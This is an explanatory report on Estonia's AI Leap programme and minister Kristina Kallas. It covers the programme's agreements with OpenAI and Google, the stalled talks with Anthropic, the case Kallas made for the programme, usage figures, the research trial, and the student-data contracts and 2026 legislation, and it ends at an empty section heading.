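# Kristina Kallas and the AI Leap programme's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

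## What is AI Leap, and which AI companies did it sign with?

Kristina Kallas has been Estonia's Minister of Education and Research since 17 April 2023 and belongs to Eesti 200, a party she helped found, according to the ministry. She still held the post on 11 November 2026, when she was due to take MPs' questions while standing in for the prime minister (Daily Baltic, *Kallas, Vahtras and Taro to face MPs’ questions*, 2026).

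AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian) is a national programme, begun in 2025, that gives Estonian schools AI tools, trains teachers to use them and studies the effects. It is named after and modelled on Tiger Leap, a 1990s programme that put computers and the internet into every Estonian school. Estonian officials routinely credit Tiger Leap with preparing the country for digital government.

Kallas is one of AI Leap's public advocates, but the idea did not start with her. Siim Sikkut, a former Estonian government chief information officer who helped launch the programme, described its origin in e-Estonia's *AI Leap 2025*, a spring 2025 interview with the state's briefing centre. The idea took shape in December 2024 at a round table that President Alar Karis held with technology entrepreneurs. Karis then gave it to his Digital Council to develop. Kallas's ministry and several entrepreneurs, including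 Jaan Tallinn, Kaarel Kotkas and Taavet Hinrikus, agreed to help. Karis announced the plan in his Independence Day speech on 24 February 2025.

The state and private backers set up the AI Leap Foundation that spring to run the programme. Ivo Visak, a former school principal, heads the foundation. The foundation, not the ministry, holds the contract with OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, so Kallas's statements about the programme are not statements by the contracting party.

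The first group, starting on 1 September 2025, was to be about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11, the first two years of upper secondary school, and 3,000 of their teachers. The foundation later raised the number of teachers to 4,700, according to AI Leap's *A New Chapter in e-Estonia's Development*.

### The announcements of February 2025

The day after the president's speech, the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research published a press release, *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (2025). The ministry wrote cautiously about the companies, saying that negotiations had begun with OpenAI and with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and that the organisers planned to involve others. The release also included friendly statements from both companies. Neerav Kingsland, then Anthropic's head of business development, said the company was proud to support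 Estonia's vision of using AI to help teachers and students, but he named no product and gave no delivery date or number of accounts. Kallas was quoted on economic competitiveness and investment in teacher training, and she mentioned neither company.

OpenAI (2025) went much further the same day, announcing that it would provide ChatGPT Edu, its version of ChatGPT for educational institutions, to all students and teachers in the secondary system, starting with grades 10 and 11 by September. The company described ChatGPT Edu as a package for large deployments, with its latest models, stronger security and administrative controls, and compliance with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It also promised technical support and access to its API, which programmers use to build applications on its models. The announcement reads as if the arrangement were settled, though OpenAI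 mentioned neither a signed contract nor Anthropic in it.

A third version appeared on Estonia.ee, an official national website. *Estonia’s groundbreaking AI Leap 2025 programme brings innovative AI tools* reproduces most of the ministry's text but replaces its neutral heading, "International partnerships", with one stating that OpenAI and Anthropic "joined the initiative". The paragraph directly beneath still describes negotiations as only beginning. The paragraph is more trustworthy than the heading because it is the ministry's own wording, while the heading looks like an editor's summary.

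Press reports in February and March 2025 gave quite different impressions of how far the talks had progressed. Writing for Euronews, Chadwick (2025), in *Estonia announces new AI initiative with OpenAI to roll out chatbots*, kept the ministry's word "negotiations" and included the two companies' statements alongside it. Others were less careful, and on 2 March Johnson (2025), in *Estonia First to Welcome ChatGPT to Schools*, reported that OpenAI had already signed an agreement.

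### How "negotiating" became "partner"

In the months that followed, published accounts often described the AI companies as partners. On 24 March, *Estonia* (2025), from Eurydice, the European Commission's information network on education, reported that negotiations had started with "partners" such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The introduction to the e-Estonia interview described both companies as already in a public-private partnership, but Sikkut said in the interview only that they were taking part in planning and that the organisers were engaging further partners. By August, Misheva (2025), in *AI Leap*, on an EU digital skills website, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and "Gemini" as taking part in the partnership. Gemini is Google's AI model, not a company, which suggests that these lists were compiled loosely.

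However, according to *For Whom and When?* on the AI Leap foundation's own site, negotiations with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others were still going on around the middle of 2025. If that was accurate, whatever OpenAI had agreed with Estonia by early March was not yet the contract to put ChatGPT into schools. According to the same page, the foundation planned to test Gemini and ChatGPT that summer; its plans did not include testing Anthropic's Claude.

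Visak's recollection fits this later timetable. He told Eesti Elu, an Estonian-Canadian newspaper, that he joined the programme in June 2025 and had since been working to begin discussions with partners "like OpenAI and Google". That is hard to reconcile with negotiations having begun in February. The most likely explanation seems to be that the February talks were preliminary and the real bargaining waited for a foundation that could sign an agreement, although Visak did not say this.

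Visak's slides for a talk on 3 October 2025 help to explain the confusion over terms. Under the title "technology partners", they used separate labels for formalised cooperation, negotiations, a test period and companies "on the radar" (Visak, 2025). A company could therefore count as a technology partner of AI Leap without having signed anything, so calling Anthropic a partner in the programme does not show that it had.

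### The agreements with OpenAI and Google

In October 2025, The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap* reported that AI Leap had reached agreements with OpenAI and Google to use specially adapted versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Kallas presented the programme at the Tallinn Digital Summit around the same time. Riin Saadjärv, the ministry's head of education technology, told the magazine that talks with the French company Mistral had not produced a usable product. Estonia was still open to adding suppliers.

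The agreement with OpenAI is better documented. Ellex, the law firm that helped set up the foundation, lists negotiating the agreement among its services and says schools get ChatGPT Edu under it. OpenAI has since publicly treated Estonia as a customer. In January 2026 it included the country in the first group of its Education for Countries scheme (OpenAI, 2026), and Visak spoke of a partnership with the company in a statement for the launch.

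The evidence for Google's agreement is a magazine's report of a deal and the fact that its product reached schools. This is enough to treat the agreement as real, but it gives less detail about what Google agreed to do. *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26* (Visak, 2026), a set of slides dated 24 August 2026, lists learning apps based on both ChatGPT and Gemini among the programme's technical work, but its usage figures for students and teachers cover only ChatGPT. The Innovator reported in October 2025 that students would choose between the two, but these figures don't show that this happened.

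The public record up to December 2026 shows no concluded agreement for Claude. The ministry announced negotiations with Anthropic in February 2025, Kingsland gave a supportive statement, and Sikkut spoke of the company's involvement in planning. The foundation still listed Anthropic among its negotiations in mid-2025, but there is no later record of the talks. The October report of concluded deals covers OpenAI and Google, and Visak's account of the first school year mentions ChatGPT and Gemini.

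Anthropic has announced national education projects elsewhere. In November 2025, it presented a pilot that would give hundreds of Icelandic teachers access to its AI, as Min (2025) reported for Euronews in *Anthropic to bring its AI to hundreds of teachers in Iceland*. Two weeks later, Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership with the government of Rwanda and the training company ALX around Chidi, a learning companion built on Claude. No comparable announcement for Estonia has surfaced. This suggests there was no deal, but less strongly than a denial would, since talks can continue or lapse without public notice. Nothing public shows whether Estonia turned Claude down, Anthropic withdrew, or the two sides never finished negotiating.

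### What teachers and students received

The programme started with teachers. From August 2025 it offered every upper secondary teacher free premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to *AI Leap*, a case study on Apolitical, a website for public servants. A note at the end of the case study discloses that it was written with help from AI. The Innovator gives a slightly narrower account, in which teachers of grades 10 and 11 had access to one of the two platforms in October. Perhaps each teacher used one while the programme supplied both. The programme also provided training and learning circles, groups in which teachers at a school compare what works in their lessons.

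Students got general access to the app only in late January 2026, after parliament had closed a legal gap. The February plan had set a start date of September 2025, and Ellex, writing when teachers were already trying out ChatGPT, expected a student version before November. About 900 students tested the app between October and December 2025.

Because of this delay, most school students did not yet have the app when OpenAI reported, on 21 January 2026, that tools like ChatGPT Edu had reached more than 30,000 students, educators and researchers in Estonia in their first year. That total included universities. In May OpenAI (2026) reported that ChatGPT Edu had reached over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers through AI Leap. The student figure is closer to the number of invitations than to the number of accounts. By Visak's figures for the same month, 19,674 students had been invited and 12,417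 had opened an account.

Students also got a different tool from teachers, who have a general-purpose assistant. The students' learning app runs on OpenAI's technology too, but OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu adapted it to put guiding questions before answers. Apolitical gives the example of a student who asks for an essay about the Greek gods. Ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay, and the student can hand it in without having thought about the subject. The learning app responds by asking what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, so the student has to work out what the task is before getting help.

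Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for the app's behaviour, and the developers continuously test the app against them and adjust it where it falls short. The criteria suggest that the app should next help the student plan the essay on the Greek gods, perhaps by settling which gods to cover and why. It should prompt the student to find mistakes in a draft and to explain the reasoning behind a claim. If the student gets lost, it should reassure them that confusion is part of learning. It should also suggest ways to practise the same skill on another subject. The app keeps its replies short and answers in Estonian except in language lessons.

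Students have had mixed reactions to this approach. Saadjärv told The Innovator that they did not like it at all at first, because they were used to getting quick answers from ChatGPT. Apolitical reports that the 900 testers liked being questioned. Both reactions appear in a spring 2026 survey of 182 students, which Visak summarised in his August slides. One student compared the app to an assistant teacher and approved of its refusal to give answers away. Others complained that it asks too many questions, or that normal ChatGPT is better. Some found the Estonian default confusing when they were studying a foreign language, so the exception for language lessons evidently did not work smoothly for everyone. The survey shows the kinds of complaints students have, but 182 responses are too few in a programme of this size to give much indication of how common they are.

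A student who finds the questions tiresome can easily switch to the free version of ChatGPT. The foundation appears to have recognised this problem, as its plan for 2026/27 includes more flexible behaviour in the app and closer ties to the Estonian curriculum.

### The extension of autumn 2026

By Visak's count, 154 of Estonia's 156 upper secondary schools had joined AI Leap by the end of the first school year. All 154 had signed up for teachers' ChatGPT accounts, but only 130 had signed up for the students' learning app.

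In its second year, the programme adds vocational schools and the new grade 10. Visak plans to add 38,000 students and 3,000 teachers. The foundation earlier broke the 38,000 down into 28,000 vocational students and 10,000 new tenth-graders. Since the first group has moved up a year, the programme now spans all three grades of upper secondary school. Eurydice, in an item dated 13 November 2026, also described AI Leap as expanding across general and vocational education.

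Vocational schools had wanted to join earlier. In *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (1 September 2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, Visak said some of their heads were cross with him for starting without them. He said the foundation waited because it did not know at first how well it could run the programme, and because vocational schools had only recently moved to four-year courses with far more general subjects, the sort of work students tend to use AI for. Training for the schools' managers was to start in September, with monthly seminars for the leaders of teachers' learning circles from November.

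The plan offers less to basic schools, which teach grades 1 to 9. As many as 15,000 of their teachers can get AI tools and training, but their pupils do not yet have access to the learning app, which the newspaper calls Iti. "We are not blind", Visak told the paper, adding that basic-school pupils use AI on a massive scale. For now they use whatever chatbots they find for themselves, and some of the people the newspaper spoke to think the foundation is too inclined to wait before acting.

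## How did Kallas justify bringing American chatbots into schools?

Kallas has defended AI Leap largely by arguing that young people will use chatbots whatever their schools do, though this wasn't her first argument. Between February 2025 and June 2026 she gave several reasons for the programme, nearly all of them reasons for using AI in schools at all. In her speeches and interviews, she discussed much less often why the AI should come from OpenAI and Google.

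### Why use AI in schools?

Her first argument was economic. In the February 2025 press release from the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research, she said that Estonia's competitiveness depended on how well it prepared young people for the age of AI. The state would therefore invest heavily in teacher training, because well-prepared teachers could put AI to good use. (Linnar Viik, one of the programme's co-founders, and not Kallas, made the point in the same release that schools can't simply ignore or ban a new technology.) The economic argument is reasonable, but it mostly supports training, since a school could teach students a good deal about AI without giving each of them a chatbot account.

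Three months later, at the Education World Forum in London, Kallas talked about Estonian society instead. The Guardian reported her remarks, and Garcia (2025) summarised them on 27 May in *Estonia to provide free AI tools and allow phones in classrooms*. She said most European countries were sceptical about technology, but Estonians, including teachers, were more open to digital tools. Estonian students use their phones in lessons when a teacher asks them to, and she had heard of no problems. She also pointed out that 16-year-olds could vote online in that October's local elections. She thought it would send a confusing message to let them vote on a phone but not use ChatGPT on it to learn.

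This openness helps explain why a minister could propose such a programme in Estonia while other countries were restricting phones, but it isn't evidence that the programme will work. The point about voting is even weaker, because it concerns how far to trust 16-year-olds, while the main worry about chatbots is that students who use them may learn less.

Kallas also told the London audience that people would either evolve into faster, higher-level thinkers or see technology take over their consciousness. At the Tallinn Digital Summit on 9 October 2025, she called AI a new evolutionary pressure, as The Baltic Times reported in *Kallas* (2025). In the same speech, she admitted that Estonia did not have all the answers, but said it wanted to be among the first to experiment, with teachers, researchers and technology companies working out together how best to use AI in education.

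Kallas gave her fullest case in Politico's interview *Kristina Kallas* (11 May 2026). She argued that students will use AI anyway, so a country that regulates it out of school risks "significant cognitive decline". She called trying to catch cheats "the wrong fight" and said schools should build AI into learning in a way that strengthens thinking. She also argued that bans provoke evasion. When she was growing up under Soviet rule, she said, people spent most of their days working out how to get round the bans. She had already redesigned her assignments at the University of Tartu after realising that students were using AI to do the old ones.

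On 1 June Kallas told The Wall Street Journal that doing nothing was "the worst option". OpenAI later used the remark in a report on education, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of that report. She seems to have disliked bans before AI Leap began. In an undated interview with TNGlobal, a technology news site, she said that prohibiting ChatGPT or paying for software that detects AI-generated text was a waste of energy and time. The interview probably predates the programme, because she did not mention AI Leap and spoke of a delay to electronic exams planned for 2025 as recent news.

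Kallas set a limit on AI use, telling Politico that children should first acquire factual knowledge, literacy, numeracy and social and emotional skills, because nobody can think critically without a basic structure of knowledge. For example, she thinks students have to know by heart the year the Second World War started. She compared AI to a calculator, whose value depends on how and when people use it. She wants students to keep writing by hand and taking notes, which helps them remember, and to use digital tools for testing, feedback and guided work with AI.

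This limit fits the programme's decision to start in grade 10, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that students will use AI anyway. Younger pupils also use chatbots, on a massive scale according to Visak, yet Kallas draws the opposite conclusion for them. These positions are consistent only if an AI tool from school benefits older students in some way that it would not benefit younger ones. So students' existing use of AI cannot justify the programme by itself, and the justification depends largely on whether the tool helps them.

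Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) cites a study from early 2024 in which 90% of Estonian upper secondary students had already used AI for learning. Ten months later, 47% of the teachers in the same study had never used it in their work.

The claim about cognitive decline has some support. The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) reports that experiments link AI to better learning when students engage with it constructively and add their own understanding, and to worse learning when they accept its output uncritically. Park also describes a spring 2026 survey by the think tank ThinkYoung of 500 students in each of ten European countries, including Estonia. Of the students whose teachers gave no guidance on AI, 36% had it do their assignments for them, compared with 18% of those who received guidance. Teachers who offer guidance may differ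 in other ways, so the guidance may not explain the whole gap. Both findings fit Kallas's view that how students use AI matters most, but they support good teaching at least as strongly as any particular app.

Her case against bans is weaker, since she offered Politico a childhood memory and no data. Schools could also do something between banning chatbots and supplying them, by leaving their use at home up to students and testing students in settings where a chatbot can't do the work. Estonia seems to want some of this too, since Garcia mentions a move away from homework essays and towards oral exams.

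### Why OpenAI and Google?

All of these arguments would apply equally to a European chatbot. The clearest explanation for choosing American suppliers came from Saadjärv, the ministry official who told The Innovator about the talks with Mistral in October 2025. She said Estonia had wanted to offer a European educational chatbot as an alternative to the American ones because of Europe's concern with digital sovereignty, meaning its wish to depend less on foreign technology. But none was available, and Mistral's product could not yet do what the Estonians wanted. She said Estonia would negotiate as soon as someone in Europe had a model that met its criteria.

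This answer is practical and plausible, but incomplete. Saadjärv did not say which criteria Mistral's product failed to meet or by how much, so outsiders can't judge whether only the largest companies could meet Estonia's requirements. A shortage of European products also doesn't explain how Estonia chose among the American ones.

No European supplier had joined by August 2026. According to Visak's slides from that month, the Institute of the Estonian Language has started testing language models on their Estonian, knowledge of Estonian culture and safety, and plans to add school subjects. Such results would make it easier to compare a new supplier with the present two.

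Kallas seems to have come closest to an answer in the TNGlobal interview. She said Estonia had "no illusions" that it could match the money and people of corporations like Microsoft or Alphabet, Google's parent company. It would therefore concentrate on adapting AI applications sensibly and using them widely in schools and universities, and treat anything it built from scratch as a bonus. This is a good argument against trying to build an Estonian rival to ChatGPT, and AI Leap has followed it closely. According to TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment*, ethicists at the University of Tartu later warned, similarly, that a home-built app might be lower in quality and security than one on a foreign cloud service.

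A country that adapts foreign technology must still choose whose technology to use and who should adapt it. In the same interview, Kallas said she hoped Estonia's own education technology companies would bring new AI applications into classrooms. For AI Leap, however, the foundation went directly to OpenAI.

### Do students choose the school's chatbot?

If students use AI anyway, a school chatbot helps only if they choose it over ordinary ones and learn more with it. Before students received the app, Visak doubted that they would choose it. Students already carried a device that answered everything, he said in ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*, a 2025 report from Estonia's public broadcaster. If the state now offered them a model that asked annoying questions, "why would anyone use it?" Aivo Vaske, an AI expert, told the broadcaster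 that he had nothing against the state's app but was sure it would not replace existing tools. He said students with homework to finish would go elsewhere if it didn't directly help them. Emma Loore Sinitamm, who oversees technology at a Tallinn upper secondary school, told The Innovator that most students wanted to keep the programs they already used.

The first figures were mixed. Apolitical reported that by March 2026, about two months after the general launch, students had activated 7,700 accounts, and just under half of those students used the app each week. In May, Politico reported that around half of 20,000 students were using it and that the rest would join over the summer. Visak gave more precise figures for May and compared them with the foundation's targets.

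| May 2026 | Students' learning app | Teachers' ChatGPT | Target for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | 19,674 | 5,174 | |
| Opened an account | 12,417 (63%) | 3,895 (75%) | 80% |
| Used it that month, as a share of accounts opened | 5,705 (46%) | 2,113 (54%) | 60% |
| Used it that month, as a share of people invited | 29% | 41% | |

Politico's "around half" therefore understates the share of students who had opened an account and greatly overstates the share who used the app in a given month. Both groups missed both targets, and the students missed them by more.

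The March and May figures also suggest that interest weakened as the app spread. Anyone who uses an app in a given week also counts as a user that month, so monthly figures should be higher than weekly ones. Yet just under half of the account holders used the app weekly in March, and only 46% used it at all in May. Perhaps the keenest students signed up first, or use dropped off towards the end of the school year. In the programme's defence, the app was still new, and Apolitical notes that AI Leap does not seek more use for its own sake, although the targets show that the foundation cares about increasing use to some extent.

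In the spring survey, 182 students rated their overall satisfaction at 3.07 out of 5, against a target of 4.2, and gave the app 3.21 for helping them learn better. Its net promoter score was −27.5. This score is based on how likely people say they are to recommend a product, and equals the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics. About 20% of the students were enthusiasts, so nearly half must have been critics. The sample was small, and people with a grievance may be more likely to fill in a survey, so the scores are better treated as a warning sign than as an estimate of what Estonian students in general think.

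Interviews help to explain the uneven take-up. Helis Luks, an intern at AI Leap, spoke to 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools between February and April 2026. She writes in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) that the schools differed widely, and that people at some of them could not even create an account or change a password. Students' use of the app varied mainly with how much they had heard about it and how interested they were. They liked its explanations and said it made them think, but they found some of its guiding questions too easy and noticed that it made things up, as ordinary chatbots do. It refused to hand over answers, which prompted some students to think and annoyed others. *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* (Shah, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal found a similar mixture: many students used the tools to explore ideas,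 some tried to get round the restrictions, and a few rejected AI altogether, one of them for fear of "brain atrophy".

These figures and interviews do not show how many students gave up ordinary ChatGPT for the school's version. A student who works through a problem with the app still counts as a user if they have another chatbot write an essay.

Teachers have taken to AI more readily. According to Apolitical, the share who had activated their premium accounts, counting ChatGPT and Gemini together, rose from 59% in December 2025 to 71% in March 2026, and the number using them each week rose from 1,456 to 3,523. Park reports that 794 of 828 teachers in the programme's spring survey said they used AI at work, and those who estimated how much time it saved them gave an average of 1.8 hours a week. Some had also begun to rethink their teaching, which is closer to what Kallas says she wants. Visak's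 slides show that 71% had changed homework because of AI by spring, up from 66% in the autumn, but only 31% had changed how they grade, up from 29%. Such small differences could easily be due to changes in who responded, since 1,117 teachers took part in the first survey and 880 in the second.

### Do students learn more with it?

Even excellent take-up would not answer this question, and OpenAI agrees. On 10 November 2026 it published *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*, which introduces its report on work with governments in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to Park, OpenAI states in the report that accounts, use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advises governments to arrange independent evaluations that a supplier cannot refuse.

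Estonia has planned for this from the start. The University of Tartu is leading a large randomised controlled trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, and Visak says it includes more than 9,000 students. Researchers assign treatments at random so that the groups start out alike and any later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Random assignment matters a great deal for an app that asks questions before it answers, because students who choose such an app are likely to be more interested in learning than those who don't, and might well do better than them even without it.

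The researchers are combining standardised tests with students' chat logs, according to Apolitical. They are also tracking motivation, persistence, learning strategies and how well students manage their own studying. Kallas told Politico that the researchers would use anonymised data to see what students ask, how long they spend with the AI, and whether they use it for deep discussion or superficial fact-checking.

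It is less clear what the researchers are comparing, because neither Apolitical nor Visak explains what each group in the trial receives. The foundation offered the app to schools across the country, which makes it hard to keep a large group of students without access. The researchers could instead vary something else, such as how strongly schools encourage students to use the app or how teachers build it into lessons. Apolitical says the trial examines how and "under what conditions" the app affects learning, which would fit such a design. Students in every group can also open an ordinary chatbot at home. If many of them do, the trial could find little difference between groups even if the app works well for students who use only the app.

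OpenAI's involvement is a further complication because the company supplies the product being tested. Shah describes researchers from Stanford and OpenAI as investigating how AI affects reasoning, retention and learning behaviour, which suggests that OpenAI's staff do some of the research. The University of Tartu is in charge, which is a real safeguard, but a study with the supplier as a partner is less independent than the kind of evaluation OpenAI recommends to governments.

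OpenAI's November 2026 report contained no measured learning results from the trial, so neither Kallas nor her critics could yet cite any from it. Apolitical and Shah both wrote that the first findings would come later in 2026. In slides from August, Visak promised interim results during the 2026/27 school year, which may refer to the same findings, and impact results in 2027/28. The expansion to vocational schools is going ahead before these results are available.

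## What do the contracts say, and what happens to student data?

The public cannot read the contract between OpenAI and the AI Leap Foundation. On 23 September 2025, Margit Sutrop, a member of the culture committee of the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, asked whether schools or lawmakers could find out its terms. Kristel Niidas of the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs replied that the contract existed but was not a public document, because the foundation is a private-law body, according to the committee's minutes (Riigikogu, 2025).

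Sutrop said she was worried about students' privacy and still wanted to know how the contracts protected it. Niidas answered that a school can comply with data protection law only if the contract clearly sets out the supplier's legal duties. She did not say what this contract contains or whether a school could read it in confidence.

A few of the terms have been reported second-hand. The Innovator reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Google may not train their language models on student data and must store data from AI Leap in agreed data centres, but it named no source for either term. Mirjam Reinthal, a legal adviser at Kallas's ministry, had told the committee in September that the contract specifies where the data are, but she did not name the place. In May 2026 Kallas described a ban on training to Politico, speaking only of OpenAI. These accounts are consistent, which gives them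 some weight, but the clauses themselves remain unpublished.

The accounts also differ on who signed. The Innovator wrote that the two companies had made data agreements with the Estonian government, while Reinthal named the foundation as OpenAI's contract partner. The magazine may have used "government" loosely, or there may be separate agreements on data. The Innovator's report is the only public account of Google's data terms, since the committee discussed only OpenAI's contract.

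By contrast, the services agreement that OpenAI signed with California State University in January 2025 is public. It forbids OpenAI from training on anything users type or receive, and from using that content to improve the service without the university's explicit agreement. It also lets the university check on the company, for example by requesting its risk assessments or, where the law requires it, arranging an independent audit.

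OpenAI's standard terms suggest what the Estonian contract might say, though the foundation may have negotiated something different. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in effect since January 2026, the company handles a customer's data only on the customer's instructions, and returns or deletes it on request when the contract ends. European customers deal with OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which may send data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) under safeguards that EU law recognises. Customers can audit OpenAI's compliance once a year at their own expense, but the results are confidential, so the foundation could not publish them if it accepted this term.

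### Who answers for a student's message?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides responsibility between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for that use. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

Reinthal told the committee that in AI Leap the school is the controller, because it decides to use the learning app and for what purpose. The school has a contract with the foundation, which is its processor, and the foundation in turn uses OpenAI, an American company, as a processor. Each school that offers the app is therefore a separate controller, but they all rely on the same foundation and on OpenAI.

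Suppose a tenth-grader asks the app for help with an essay and mentions that she can't concentrate since she stopped taking her medication. Her school has arranged her account, which usually requires a name and an email address. OpenAI's technology receives her message and produces the reply. Legally, OpenAI handles the message for the foundation under their unpublished contract, and the foundation handles it for the school under a second contract. Reinthal said the contract between the school and the foundation must set the conditions for handling data. OpenAI's contract then has to be at least as strict, because otherwise the foundation couldn't keep its promises to schools.

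If the message leaked, OpenAI would tell its customer, the foundation, without undue delay under its standard terms, and the foundation would have to tell the school. The school might then have to notify Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate and, in some cases, the student.

The school is also the first body that must answer to her, even if the fault lay in a data centre unknown to the school. The school could then seek compensation from the foundation, and the foundation from OpenAI. How much either could recover is unclear, because the limits on OpenAI's liability in Estonia are not public.

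Sutrop recalled that a week earlier the committee had argued over whether a school could be the controller of chats that students write themselves and that the school can't open. Reinthal answered that the school is the controller because it chooses the purpose. Niidas said nobody could claim that the school was always the only controller, since the application might also be one in some situations, depending on what it does and how it is built.

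Her caution matters because OpenAI is also a partner in the research trial. A company that only runs the app as instructed fits the description of a processor. If its staff also help decide what to study in students' chats, that description may no longer cover everything the company does.

In its September 2026 guidance, *Rakenduste kasutamine haridusasutuste töös* (Andmekaitse Inspektsioon, 2026), the Inspectorate tells schools to find out which country the data is held in and which subcontractors the supplier uses, and to prefer applications that keep data within the European Economic Area. Schools should also check whether the supplier trains its models on what users enter and whether settings can prevent this. Schools are responsible for preventing such training if it would take the data outside their control.

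A head teacher in AI Leap has no direct contract with OpenAI, so the school can answer these questions only as far as the foundation shares what it knows. A published summary of the data terms would help every school in the programme, and it wouldn't have to reveal the price.

### Why did students have to wait for a new law?

Students were supposed to get access in September 2025, but schools had no clear legal basis for handling student data in an AI application. After the Inspectorate pointed this out, Kallas's ministry proposed an amendment, according to the bill's explanatory memorandum, *Seletuskiri põhikooli- ja gümnaasiumiseaduse ning kutseõppeasutuse seaduse muutmise seadus* (Riigikogu, 2025).

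Schools already handled plenty of personal data, but the existing law only listed the records a school must keep, such as the student register and the class journal, and let the minister decide what went into them. Chatbot conversations are not among those records. Under the GDPR, a public body that handles personal data to carry out a public task needs a law that sets the purpose. Handling sensitive data, such as health information, also requires explicit permission in law. Estonia's constitution likewise requires a law for any intrusion on privacy.

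Parliament added the new rules to a bill on teachers' careers and the appraisal of head teachers, which the government had introduced in May 2025. The culture committee discussed the AI provisions at four meetings between 16 September and 4 November. It considered also covering school email accounts and study information systems but decided this needed more preparation. Parliament passed the bill on 17 December, and the AI section took effect on 8 January 2026. Students got general access to the app later that month.

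About 900 students tested the app that autumn, before the new section existed. Their schools would have needed another legal basis, perhaps consent, but the memorandum doesn't discuss the test.

### What does the law allow?

The adopted text, section 20¹ of Riigikogu's *Basic Schools and Upper Secondary Schools Act* (2010), allows a school to process a student's personal data to use an AI application in "educational activities". It mentions neither AI Leap nor any company. The data can include general details about the student, anything the student enters for schoolwork, and anything else the student types. The last two categories may include sensitive data.

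This is broader than the Inspectorate first wanted. In mid-September it held that schools must not collect sensitive data. A week later its lawyer, Irina Meldjuk, told the committee that after thorough discussion the law would allow students to enter such data for learning. The memorandum says a ban would have been hard to apply because a student who had to analyse their own height and weight for a class might decide to use the app. And no one can stop students from telling a chatbot about things unrelated to school.

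The law therefore accepts that sensitive messages will arrive and tries to limit what happens to them:

- The school may keep the data for no more than three months after the student leaves. For someone who starts grade 10 in September and graduates on time, that could still mean about three years. Each school has to set its own period and should not keep data for longer than it needs.
- Students must be able to delete whatever they entered outside their schoolwork. If the application can't separate schoolwork from other messages, they must be able to delete everything.
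- School staff must not have access to messages unrelated to schoolwork. If the application can't tell the difference, staff must not have access to anything the student entered.

The memorandum gives chatbots as an example of an application that can't separate the two. So unless the learning app can separate them, the student who mentioned her medication can delete the whole conversation, and her teacher can't open it. This protects her, but it also means her school is responsible for messages it isn't allowed to read.

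Sutrop wanted the law to leave room for AI that supports students' mental and emotional health, because a student's state of mind affects how well they learn. She also said teachers might sometimes need access to a student's data, for instance to tailor that student's learning. Reinthal said the ministry had deliberately taken a conservative approach, limited to learning, and would not use the provision for monitoring or mental health support.

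The law became looser on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's traits or behaviour. Niidas said an earlier draft had banned it, but that the ban would have prevented personalised learning. Profiling is now lawful as long as it doesn't significantly harm the student. The GDPR still restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone, so a school can't base a grade solely on an AI application's conclusions unless a specific law allows it.

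As the minister responsible, Kallas can add safeguards by regulation, either for a type of AI application or for a particular one. She could, for example, shorten the time that schools may keep data. She cannot loosen the rules this way. When Sutrop asked whether a minister could permit new uses, Reinthal said only parliament could do that. Henrik Trasberg, a legal adviser at the justice ministry, described the power as a way to step in quickly if a school abused its broad permission.

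The section applies to both basic and upper secondary schools, so it isn't why younger pupils still lack the learning app. Vocational schools, which joined the programme in autumn 2026, come under a separate act. The memorandum lists only basic and upper secondary students as affected, so vocational schools need another legal basis.

### Can a school be stricter than the law?

Some schools have tried to keep personal data out of chatbots altogether. Hugo Treffner Gymnasium, an upper secondary school in Tartu, set out its rules in *TI-rakenduse kasutamise kord* (2026), which took effect on 19 January 2026. The rules forbid students to enter any personal data, including their own names and addresses, so they may not ask a chatbot for the quickest way to their home address or upload a class photo to turn it into a comic. Teachers may not paste in a list of students with their grades.

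Estonia's Information System Authority, which is responsible for cybersecurity, had called for rules of this kind soon after the programme's launch. Lauri Tankler, the authority's head of research and development, warned in ERR News' *How will Estonia's new AI initiative change schools?* that without such rules students would upload school papers and private documents from home, hoping AI would do something useful with them.

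Such rules probably reduce how much personal data reaches the supplier, but they are hard to enforce when staff can't read the chats. Students may also break them without noticing, since anyone asking for help with a personal essay will naturally write about their own life. The law seems to account for this more realistically than the school's rules do.

### Can the companies or researchers use the chats?

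The act does not mention training AI models. The ban comes from the memorandum's interpretation that, because a school may use the data only for educational activities, nobody may use them to train the application. Schools have to take this into account when they sign contracts. In practice, much therefore depends on the contract between the foundation and OpenAI.

A footnote in the memorandum says the restriction doesn't rule out scientific research, because the GDPR treats it as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data. The committee had asked in September whether researchers could study AI Leap under the new law. Reinthal replied that the programme could technically use anonymised data and would face no legal obstacle in doing so. Trasberg warned that contracts and the platforms' own restrictions could still be obstacles.

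On 23 December 2025, six days after parliament passed the amendment, the ministry asked the Data Protection Inspectorate for permission to process student data for research without consent. The plan was to give researchers filtered chat content and link it to other records about the students. The Inspectorate replied on 15 January 2026 with five questions, without approving or refusing the request. This exchange alone doesn't establish whether the research went ahead on the terms the ministry had proposed.

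Judging by the request, the ministry originally expected researchers to work, at some stage, with data that still counted as personal. By Reinthal's account, there would have been no legal obstacle to remove if researchers had needed only anonymous data.

### How do Kallas's assurances compare?

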